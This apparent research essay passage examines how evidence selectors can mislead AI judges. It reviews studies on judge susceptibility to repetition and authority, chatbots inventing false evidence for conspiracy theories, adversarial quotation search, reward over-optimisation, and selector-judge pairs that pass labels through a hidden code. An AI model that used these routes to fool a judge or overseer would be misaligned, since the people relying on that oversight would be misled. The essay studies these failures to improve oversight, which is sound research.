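Correlations can mislead, so the researchers also edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the text sound more objective had no effect or a slightly negative one. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question, followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. The models also described their own reactions poorly. Their ratings of how convincing a paragraph was, from 1 to 5, bore little relation to which paragraphs won.

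A judge can reasonably value relevance, but a wrong answer can be relevant too. A selector trained to convince such a judge would learn to pick sentences that echo the question. It would have picked the carelessness sentence, which happens to be right, but it would also pick any sentence that rejects a wrong answer in the question's own words.

*MillStone* (2025) objects that the prompts in the 2024 experiments weren't neutral and may alone have strongly tilted the answers. It also cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that rewriting a text to include statistics and quotations greatly improved its rank in AI-powered search. That finding makes it risky to say that models ignore style, though it doesn't flatly contradict the 2024 result, because appearing prominently in a search answer is a different outcome from deciding a yes-or-no question.

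Later tests found more sensitivity to style. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), most of the models kept the same judgement more than half the time when an argument's emotional wording changed. When their judgement did change, emotion usually made the argument more convincing, as with people. Larger models generally agreed better with human judgements.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared people with eight models on whether a discussion would change someone's mind. Of nine features of the text, four had effects in the same direction for people and models, while the other five had opposite effects or mattered to only one group. Even when the direction was the same, the size of the effect could differ considerably. The same increase in the length of the opening post, which sets out the view under discussion, lowered the odds of a change of mind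 by about 5% for people and 17% for models. Evidence that convinces a model will therefore often convince people, as it did in 2019, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

### Who said it, and how often

Following the 2024 work on a text's content and style, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied the effect of its source in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or company, and attributed each table to an invented source. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Nearly all of the models ranked sources the same way, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last.

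Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was about the same, 34 points, when two different users each had a copy of the table. But it was only 6 points when two users shared a single table, which added a source without repeating any text. The second copy of the text therefore affected the models much more than the second user did. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues cut the effect by up to 79% in one small model by combining training and prompting.

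Expert endorsement can likewise raise or lower a model's accuracy. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gave models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each with an answer endorsed by someone ranging from a student to a professor or senior practitioner. Correct endorsements improved accuracy more when the endorser was more expert, but wrong endorsements from experts lowered it considerably. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as easy to sway as the others, and models were swayed most in mathematics.

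The newest models differ on this. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree and no check has yet settled the matter. Each source has a track record of earlier reports that turned out right or wrong. They swapped only the two track records and measured how far the model's choice moved. They separately asked which source had the better record. The table gives some results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios, and its last three columns show the size of the shift in percentage points.

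| Model | Names the better source | Swapping track records | Independent reports | Order of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

All six models can tell which source has been more reliable, but they range from always acting on it (GPT-6 Sol) to never doing so (Qwen3.8-27B). GPT-5.4 mostly goes by whether the reports rest on independent observations, which GPT-6 Sol hardly uses in this comparison. All six were at least 96% accurate once a trusted record settled the disputed fact, so a test with clear answers wouldn't have revealed these differences. The prompt can also change how models weigh evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit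 principle for doing so, the effect of track records on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models grew by 39 and 47 points.

A good track record and independent confirmation make a claim more likely to be true, so a judge that uses them should give right answers more of an advantage. That helps when a selector draws on many documents. It doesn't help with the lease or the fire passage, where every sentence has the same source, so the hay sentence is as trustworthy as the carelessness sentence. Repetition can matter even within a single document, because a long document often makes the same point several times and a selector could quote every instance to a model judge that is swayed by repeated text.

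### Arguing for one's own view

So far, the evidence has been selected by a model or supplied by an experimenter. A model that writes its own arguments might be at a further disadvantage when it defends something it takes to be false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* with subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam.

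They first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions, repeating each one several times and in different wordings. They treated a stance as the model's belief if it stayed the same throughout, and kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each, and also argued alone as consultants. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

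All four models won more often when they argued for their own view, whether or not they had an opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it's harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But GPT-5 also compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without knowing which one matched the model's own view. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though they won less often.

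Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, for whom lying takes effort and may produce more elaborate stories. A simpler explanation may be that the debaters and the judge shared opinions. On any given question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time in debates, whoever was arguing, which Carro and colleagues attribute largely to its prior beliefs. Chat models from different companies probably agree on whether students should cheat. If so, a debater arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view as well, and could win with a weaker argument. Having every model argue both sides made the contest fair between models, but it couldn't remove this advantage. The questions also have no answer key, so the experiment can show an advantage for familiar opinions but not for correct answers.

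Before some contests, the debaters read a description of a judge whose character conflicted with their own view, and could then choose which side to defend. They often dropped their own view to suit the judge described. This probably made them win less often, since the actual judge had instructions to stay objective.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with human judges and mostly false claims. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each then had a short written conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

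| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguing for the truth was not appreciably more persuasive than arguing against it. With GPT-4o, the differences between arguing for and against conspiracy theories were within chance. Among the newer models, Gemini moved people further away from conspiracy theories than towards them, and Claude did the opposite. The instructions allowed these models to invent evidence, and most did so freely. Automated fact-checking found that 41% of Claude's claims supporting conspiracy theories were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

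True cases did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, twice the share among those who heard the case for one. When people who had heard a false case had a second conversation that corrected it, their belief fell below its starting level.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It also had instructions to promote the theories, but it argued against them in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The truth had an advantage with this model because the model mostly refused to follow its instructions.

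In one study, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" for whichever side it was on. The case against conspiracy theories remained just as persuasive, but the case for them became less so. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was meant to argue for a theory, it didn't really do so, often because it began listing facts and ended up on the other side. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory with 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had. When the comparison was limited to conversations in which the model would argue either side, the case against was more persuasive by about 3 points, a difference only just distinguishable from chance.

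Accurate statements can therefore still mislead people, usually because the model leaves out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points with the unguarded model, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 under the accuracy rule.

People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the study of newer models, participants also wrote a post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and neither rise was clearly more than chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear sharing something false would harm their reputation. A selector's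 reward usually depends on what the judge believes or picks, and false claims did better on belief than on willingness to post.

### Where a truth advantage comes from

These results are too different in kind to average, but they suggest several separate sources of a truth advantage. A lone selector might have only some of them.

Much of the right answer's apparent advantage on RACE came from what readers knew or could guess beforehand. Readers can't rely on this in the cases that matter for oversight. For example, someone who has no idea whether a 300-page lease lets the tenant leave early won't favor the right answer before seeing the evidence.

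Right answers also have an advantage when the text contains nothing that supports a wrong one, as on SQuAD. The advantage was large on DREAM and small on RACE. I expect it to be even smaller in long documents, where a selector can search thousands of sentences for one that seems to support a wrong answer out of context, but none of these experiments varied text length while keeping the question the same.

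A selector that can only quote from an accurate source is limited to true statements, much as GPT-4o was under the rule Costello and colleagues gave it. That rule weakened the case for the false side by about a third and left the case for the true side intact. The exact figure won't carry over to selectors, because GPT-4o could draw on everything it had learned and explain its points, but the restriction will probably still weaken the false side's case more.

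The remaining source, reluctance to argue for falsehoods, was the strongest in the conspiracy studies and is the one that selector training removes. Unlike GPT-5.2, the 2019 selectors couldn't decline to argue for a false claim.

A lone selector restricted to genuine quotations probably finds it somewhat easier to convince a judge of a right answer than a wrong one, though this advantage likely varies a good deal with the material and may shrink as selectors get better at reading. For a new kind of document, someone would have to measure the advantage on questions with known answers and include a group of judges who see no evidence. Without that group, the 74.6% on RACE would have suggested a much larger advantage than there was.

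## Why can a true quotation, chosen because it convinces, mislead?

A fully accurate quotation can still lead the judge to the wrong answer. The judge may react to an irrelevant detail in it or give it too much weight, or the quotation may be a rare exception in a long text. No single remedy covers all of these, because a more capable judge is harder to distract but still can't see what the selector left out.

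### Reactions to irrelevant sentences

The question asks for Yueyang Tower's former name and offers South Tower, Xianmei Tower, Sanzui Tower and Baling Tower. The passage directly gives the answer, South Tower, which is what a general named the tower after rebuilding it in the eighth century. Xianmei and Sanzui are nearby pavilions, and Baling Jun was an old name for the city.

For each option, a search selector found a sentence that made the judge model choose it. A selector for Baling Tower can quote a sentence about an old name, which a hurried person might also misread. A person would have no similar reason to misread the sentences for Xianmei and Sanzui. Perez and colleagues call these sentences adversarial examples, meaning inputs that affect a neural network in ways that would surprise a person.

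Sentences that a judge reacts to wrongly may be rare in ordinary reading, but a selector searches for them. Suppose a judge reacts wrongly to a random 5% of sentences. A selector that tries all 18 sentences of an average RACE passage will find at least one such sentence 60% of the time, and one that tries all 6,000 sentences of a lease is practically certain to. A judge's error rate on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on text that a selector has picked.

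Learned selectors seem to find fewer of these sentences. Perez and colleagues also suggest showing the judge evidence for several answers at once. They report that the judge model answered the tower question correctly when given all four sentences, although their caption, apparently by mistake, gives the letter for Xianmei Tower.

### Rare sentences in a long text

Now suppose the judge has no such flaw and knows exactly how much a sentence should count. In this invented example, each sentence of a text independently has a 20% chance of looking like strong support for an answer if the answer is true, and a 2% chance if the answer is false.

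A sentence that a reader picks at random is ten times as likely to look like strong support if the answer is true as it is if the answer is false. This likelihood ratio multiplies the reader's odds, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 91% after finding such a sentence.

A selector doesn't pick at random. It shows a strong sentence whenever the text has one, so the reader learns only that the text has at least one. For a text of $m$ sentences, the likelihood ratio of that fact is

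$$\frac{1-(1-0.2)^m}{1-(1-0.02)^m}$$

| Sentences searched | Finds strong support for a true answer | Finds strong support for a false answer | Likelihood ratio | Belief should move from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 54% |

The reader may see the same sentence in all three cases. A reader who doesn't know about the search will move to 91% each time, which is far too high for the longest text. If the text bears on two rival answers, it has on average 20 strong sentences for the true one and two for the false one. The selector for the false answer shows one of the two sentences that support it and omits the 20 that support the true answer.

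Requiring several sentences helps. A text of 100 sentences has five or more strong ones for a false answer only about 5% of the time, and nearly always has them for a true answer, so five strong sentences give a likelihood ratio of about 20. A reader who treated them as five random sentences and multiplied their ratios would wrongly get 100,000.

Sentences in a real text aren't independent, since a writer who makes a misleading remark often repeats or explains it. Suppose the 100 sentences form ten blocks of ten, and either all the sentences in a block are strong or none are. The text then behaves like a text of ten independent sentences. One strong sentence gives a ratio of 4.9 instead of 1.15, but five strong sentences also give only 4.9, because they can all come from one block.

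### The highest score is usually too high

Even a judge whose mistakes cancel out on average will tend to overrate the sentence that a selector picks. Suppose the judge's score for sentence $j$ is

$$S_j=T_j+\varepsilon_j$$

where $T_j$ is the sentence's true support for the answer and $\varepsilon_j$ is the judge's error. Both are normally distributed around zero, independently of each other and from one sentence to the next, with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. A random sentence has an expected error of zero.

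The selector takes the highest of $m$ scores. Let $c_m$ be the average highest value in $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. The scores have variance $\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, so the best one averages $c_m\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$. Of any given score, the share that comes from error is on average $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$. Multiplying the two gives the expected error of the selected sentence:

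$$E[\varepsilon_{\text{best}}]=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}\;c_m$$

When both variances are 1, the average error in the winning score is about 1.09 for ten sentences and 1.77 for 100. The selected sentence's true support is on average just as large, so the sentence is better than a random one, but its advantage is only half what its score indicates. If the error variance is four times the variance of true support, error makes up four-fifths of the winning score on average. If nothing in the text supports a false answer, every $T_j$ is zero and the winning score is all error.

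Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones are so rare. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how other kinds of error affect best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A selector that picks one sentence from a text to show works the same way. The table gives their results for cases where true quality has an upper limit. In the first three rows, the errors don't depend on quality.

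| Errors in the score | True quality of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Ends up no better than a random pick |
| Normal, but most variable for poor candidates | Can end up worse than a random pick |

An extremely high score can come from a good candidate with a moderate error or from an ordinary candidate with a larger one. If errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is much less likely than the last, so as the score rises, a good candidate soon becomes the more likely explanation. If errors have heavy tails, a huge error is only slightly more likely than one a little larger, so the winning score is almost no evidence of quality.

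The last row may be the most relevant to selectors. A judge's reaction to a sentence that plainly answers the question is probably fairly predictable, while its reaction to an irrelevant sentence could be almost anything. The highest score would then often go to an irrelevant sentence, as may have happened with the pavilions. This can happen even when a scorer performs well on average. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the winner got worse as N grew even though the scorer had a rank accuracy of 83%. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, and an average over all candidates hardly reflects how the scorer performs in that top 1%.

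In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar results for quality without an upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model scores that looked roughly normal, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed too. However, their proof that light tails lead to good outcomes also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they think is false in practice.

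Measurements support that doubt. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual experiment, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters and its preferences serve to train a smaller proxy. Optimising the proxy's score almost always raises that score, but beyond some point the gold score falls. This is over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the gold score under best-of-n selection follows

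$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model normally writes. It grows slowly, from about 1.2 for the best of ten to 1.9 for the best of 100. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Independent normal errors can't produce such a fall, so the proxies' errors must have been of some other kind. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but using a larger model to write the answers left the gap between proxy and gold scores about the same. For selectors, this suggests that improving the judge helps more than improving the selector.

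More recent results are milder. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question, and found declines rarely and only in code generation. They then had four reward models choose among 256 answers to each maths problem, and found no clear decline when the models could read both question and answer. When one of them read only the answers, accuracy peaked when it chose among four and was six points lower when it chose among 256. This decline disappeared when the input kept a masked question in the usual place, so the unfamiliar format probably mattered more than the missing information.

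These findings are reassuring about choosing among honest attempts at a right answer, but less so about choosing support for a false one, because the pool may then contain no good candidates.

### Inferring the worst from silence

So far the reader has mostly taken the evidence at face value. In the economics of disclosure, a reader who knows the sender's motive can learn much more from it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it contains and can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers reason that a seller with seven would have promised seven, so there must be exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being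 vague, and so states the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version, in which a salesman has $N$ pieces of data about a product and may hide them but not misreport them. Because he can disclose everything, he never gives a report that leaves a worse impression than full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate of quality is therefore always at least as high as the data justify. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy won't overestimate quality on average. The estimate must then match the data every time, so the salesman has hidden nothing that would change it.

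Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ items, which is closer to the position of someone reading selected evidence. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the $k$ most favourable items and the buyer assumes that every hidden item is no better than the worst one shown. A sceptic who reasons this way about the invented text of 100 sentences is very hard to fool. If a selector may show five strong sentences but shows only one, the reader can infer that there was no second. Having exactly one is about 50 million times as likely for a false answer as for a true one, so the reader should reject the answer. The ratio is this large only because the sentences are independent, but the reader is right to count the missing sentences against the answer.

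The assumption that the seller can't lie carries over well, since a selector that can only quote can't lie either. The rest of the argument depends on what the reader knows, and someone reading excerpts from a long text may not know enough. Grossman's buyers know how large the box is and that the seller has counted the apples. Someone reading three clauses from a lease knows that it has 300 pages, but not how many clauses deal with leaving early. Milgrom mentions that $N$ could be unknown to the buyer, but doesn't explore that case.

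The reader also has to know that the selector would have found better evidence if it existed. A selector the reader doesn't know may have overlooked the decisive clause, or ranked it low because the judge it trained on didn't respond to it. A reader who takes the lack of better evidence as a sign that the answer is false will then reject some true answers. The same doubt makes false answers harder to detect, because the reader can't tell whether better evidence doesn't exist or the selector failed to pick it.

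An omission is informative only if the sender could have included what was left out. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires the buyer to be able to detect when the seller is concealing something, but a selector with room for three sentences leaves out nearly everything, whichever answer it supports. Grossman likewise assumes that disclosure costs almost nothing. He notes that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. Reading the whole lease takes less time than that, but the selector is there so that the judge doesn't have to read it.

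Apples are also easier to interpret than sentences. Everyone agrees that seven apples are better than six, but the hay sentence seemed to support an answer only because readers hadn't seen the lines before it. A reader who assumes the worst about the hidden sentences can still misread the visible one.

Selected evidence can still be useful without full disclosure. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether the most favourable items from a larger pool are more or less informative than the same number of random items. In their simplest case, the reader sees one item, which equals the unknown truth plus random noise. They found that the most favourable item is more informative than a random one when the noise is normal, less informative when it is exponential, and equally informative when it follows a Gumbel distribution. The standard deviation of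 the noise in the most favourable item helps explain these differences.

| Items in the pool | Normal | Exponential | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Selecting the best item from a pool pushes its noise upwards, but a reader who knows the size of the pool can subtract the average push, leaving only the random variation around it. If the noise is normal, this variation shrinks as the pool grows, and in an unlimited pool the best item alone would fully reveal the truth. Search did so much damage in the likelihood-ratio example because each sentence there was either strong or not. The best sentence for either answer soon reached the top level, and the reader could then see no difference between the two.

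A reader who doesn't know the size of the pool can't correct for the selection. Suppose the noise is standard normal and a true answer adds 1 to every item's score. The best of ten items for a true answer then averages 2.54, and the best of 100 for a false answer averages 2.51, so the reader can barely tell the two apart by score.

In a 2018 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that milder uncertainty about the size of the pool is less harmful. With normally distributed noise and an equal chance that the pool held one item or two, the reader often still did better than with a random item. Even a reader unaware of any selection could gain if they started out strongly inclined to reject. Such a reader requires such strong evidence that few false claims pass even with selection, while selection lets noticeably more true ones through. But not knowing whether the pool held one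 item or two is much milder uncertainty than not knowing whether a selector searched ten clauses or 6,000 sentences.

People may also not discount selected evidence as the theory predicts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which some participants played researchers, who could manipulate a sample to win approval, and others played evaluators, who decided whether to grant it. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, which suggests that the evaluators didn't correct enough for the manipulation.

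A reader could instead learn from experience how much to discount a selector's quotations, by seeing many of them and later finding out whether the answers they supported were right. The practice texts would need to be about as long as the real ones, because a reader who had practiced on short school passages would discount quotations from a 300-page lease far too little.

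## What goes wrong when the selector and the judge are trained together?

A judge that learns from selected evidence might learn to discount it, but might also learn to treat the selection itself as a signal. Perez and colleagues prevented this by first training their judge on full passages, then freezing it while the selectors learned. The earlier design by Lei and colleagues lacked this protection because it trained the selector and judge together.

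In that design, the selector picks words from a review and the judge predicts the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. The selector has no assigned answer, and nobody marks which words matter. Let $x$ be the text, $y$ the true ratings, and $z_t$ a number that is 1 if the selector picks word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the selector and judge with the lowest expected cost:

$$\min_{\text{sel},\,\text{judge}}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{sel}(x)}\Big[\lVert\text{judge}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|\Big]$$

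The first term is the judge's squared error. The second penalizes each selected word, and the third penalizes each break between selected words, so the selector learns to pick short phrases rather than scattered words.

This worked well on beer reviews. When the selector picked 14% of the words to predict the rating for looks, 96% of those words came from sentences that people had marked as describing looks. But the training objective doesn't require the selected words to support the rating, only to let this particular judge predict it.

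### A private code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a selector trained together with its judge can work out the label from the full text and signal it through its choice of words, even when those words aren't evidence for the label. Suppose every review is either positive or negative, and the selector picks the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The judge can then get every label right from the word's position alone, even if the word is "the". Because the extract is also only one word long, the loss is about as low as it can be. In the same way, a selector could signal any of four answers by its choice among the 18 sentences of an average RACE passage.

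Something like this seems to happen in practice. When Yu and colleagues limited Lei's design to very short extracts, the selector mostly picked colour words. It took only "dark-brown/black color" from a review that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most reviews of a beer's looks begin with its colour, so a selector can use some colours to mean good and others to mean bad. Colour might also be slightly related to the rating, so this doesn't prove that the selector was using a code. The judge was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews, which suggests that the selector and judge had learned something that didn't carry over to new reviews.

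Yu and colleagues also built a selector that first predicts the label, then uses that prediction to pick words. This improved accuracy, as they intended, but it also made it even easier for the selector to pass the label to the judge through a code. The table shows results for extracts of 10% of the words, and "check" refers to their remedy.

| Design | Judge's accuracy | Selected words that describe looks |
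|---|---|---|
| Lei's design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Lei's design with the check | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector predicts the label first | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector predicts the label first, with the check | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The most accurate judge had the worst extracts. Its accuracy was 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a model that read everything, so anyone who used the judge's accuracy to measure the quality of the extracts would have chosen this design.

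### Reading what the selector left out

A selector that signals with trivial words leaves the real evidence behind. The check therefore adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If $R$ is the selected text, $R^c$ the rest, and $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ the remaining uncertainty about the label, Yu and colleagues require

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\ge H(Y\mid R)+h$$

Training penalizes the selector whenever the third network's loss doesn't exceed the judge's by at least a margin $h$, so the leftovers must be less informative than the extract.

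On reviews that discuss only a beer's looks, the selector that predicts the label first left out so much evidence that a network reading only the text it left out was 85.8% accurate, against 87.0% for the judge. Adding the check lowered these figures to 73.6% and 85.3%. The check helped, but 73.6% is still far above the 51.3% that a network scores with nothing to read.

The check works poorly when a text contains more evidence than fits in the extract. When the task was to find similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, the selected fifth of the words scored 48.6 and the other four-fifths scored 48.4. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to their training procedure and partly to the number of informative words in each question. A long lease would probably cause the same problem because it may state one rule in several places.

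A version of this check could also expose some cherry-picking. If a model reads everything the selector left out and reaches a different answer, the selection probably wasn't representative.

### Adding a hostile selector

Another remedy is to add a selector that tries to exploit the code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses two selectors. A helpful one, Merlin, picks features to lead the judge, Arthur, to the right label, while a hostile one, Morgana, picks features from the same input to lead it to the wrong label. The judge isn't told which selector picked the features, and it may answer "don't know". The names Merlin and Arthur come from a type of proof in complexity theory, in which a powerful wizard tries to convince a sceptical king.

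In one toy case, the pictures are of boats and islands, and all of them show both sea and sky. The helpful selector shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and the judge learns to read these patches as labels. A hostile selector can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and the judge answers "island". To avoid this mistake, the judge has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. The helpful selector then gets no reward for showing either patch, so for a picture of a boat it has to show the boat itself.

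Wäldchen and colleagues tested the idea on census data with a deliberately biased system. The judge had to accept only men, and the selector could show one fact about each person but was penalized for showing their sex. Without a hostile selector, the helpful selector showed education for men and working hours for women, and the judge still discriminated. When they trained the judge to resist a hostile selector at least 90% of the time, the helpful selector switched to showing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance.

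### What the guarantee requires

Completeness is the probability that the judge gives the right label when the helpful selector chooses the evidence. Soundness is the probability that the judge avoids the wrong label when the hostile selector chooses it, either by answering correctly or by answering "don't know". Each is the lower of the values for the two labels. The errors $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are how far completeness and soundness fall below 100%, and anyone can measure them on test data.

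The guarantee concerns the precision of the helpful selector's features. To calculate it, take a feature the selector has picked, find all the inputs that contain this feature, and count how many have the same label as the input it came from. With two equally common labels, a feature with 50% precision is worthless as evidence. Averaged over all inputs, precision is at least

$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+r\,\epsilon_s/B},\qquad\text{where } r=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

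$B$ is the ratio of the more common label to the rarer one. The main assumptions concern $\alpha$ and $\kappa$.

The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares the two selectors on inputs that contain features the helpful one uses successfully:

$$\alpha=\min_{l}\frac{P(\text{hostile selector makes the judge answer } l\mid\text{true label is not } l)}{P(\text{helpful selector makes the judge answer } l\mid\text{true label is } l)}$$

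If both errors are 10% and $\alpha$, $\kappa$ and $B$ are all 1, the guaranteed precision is 80%. If the hostile selector succeeds only a tenth as often as the helpful one, the guarantee drops to 37%, which is too low to be useful.

The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ measures whether features spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so it carries no information about the class. Yet if a selector shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, the judge will be right on 12 of the 14 pictures. The hostile selector can fool it only on the other two.

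Both errors are therefore one in seven. Among pictures with fish, a given fish appears in every picture of the second class but only one in six of the first, so $\kappa$ is 6. The formula then guarantees a precision of at least 36%, which holds because the true precision is 50%. Assuming that $\kappa$ is 1 would give a false guarantee of 71%. Examining what the selector leaves behind doesn't help here either, because 12 of the pictures have nothing left once it has taken its fish or fruit.

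No current method can confirm that a real dataset has a small $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues can prove only that $\kappa$ is no larger than the number of features a single input can contain, which is 18 when each feature is one sentence from an average RACE passage, and 6,000 for the lease. They suspect that a selector would have trouble finding the features that make $\kappa$ large, even where they exist. On images of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated without correcting for $\kappa$ or $\alpha$. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a later attempt to scale up such games, repeats the warning that a large $\kappa$ lets the helpful selector succeed with uninformative features.

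Precision is also less meaningful for sentences than for patches of a picture, because a sentence that occurs in only one text has 100% precision regardless of its content.

### Judges that answer from documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applied this training to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. A helpful selector and a hostile one each hide one sentence at a time, record how the model's answer changes, and then hide the 60% of sentences that best serves their purpose. The model has to give the right answer from the helpful selector's version, but may also answer "Reject" when given the hostile one.

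The table shows how often Qwen3-4B avoided a wrong answer on the hostile version, counting only questions it answered correctly from the full text.

| Test | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After training with both selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 39% | 24% | 92% |
| TriviaQA | 91% | 92% | 85% |

Accuracy on the full text was within two points of ordinary fine-tuning on all three tests. The improvement on HotpotQA was very large, probably because every question there has an answer, so ordinary fine-tuning includes no examples where the model should decline. This model got slightly worse on TriviaQA.

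Deiseroth and colleagues use the two error rates to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the information that passes from document to answer. At 90% completeness and soundness, the minimum is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. But they assume that $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are about 1. If the hostile selector were only half as successful as the helpful one, the minimum would be 0.14 bits.

*Bounding Hallucinations*, an online article by Parcalabescu about the same project, argues that a weak hostile selector only makes the guarantee pessimistic. This seems wrong, because a weak hostile selector fools the judge less often, which lowers the measured $\epsilon_s$ and makes the guarantee look better than it is. In the experiments by Wäldchen and colleagues, the bound was too pessimistic when the hostile selector was the stronger of the two. More reassuringly, the article reports that hiding sentences one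 at a time gives nearly the same selections as an exhaustive search. That comparison must have used fairly short texts, though, because 40 sentences allow more than a trillion selections.

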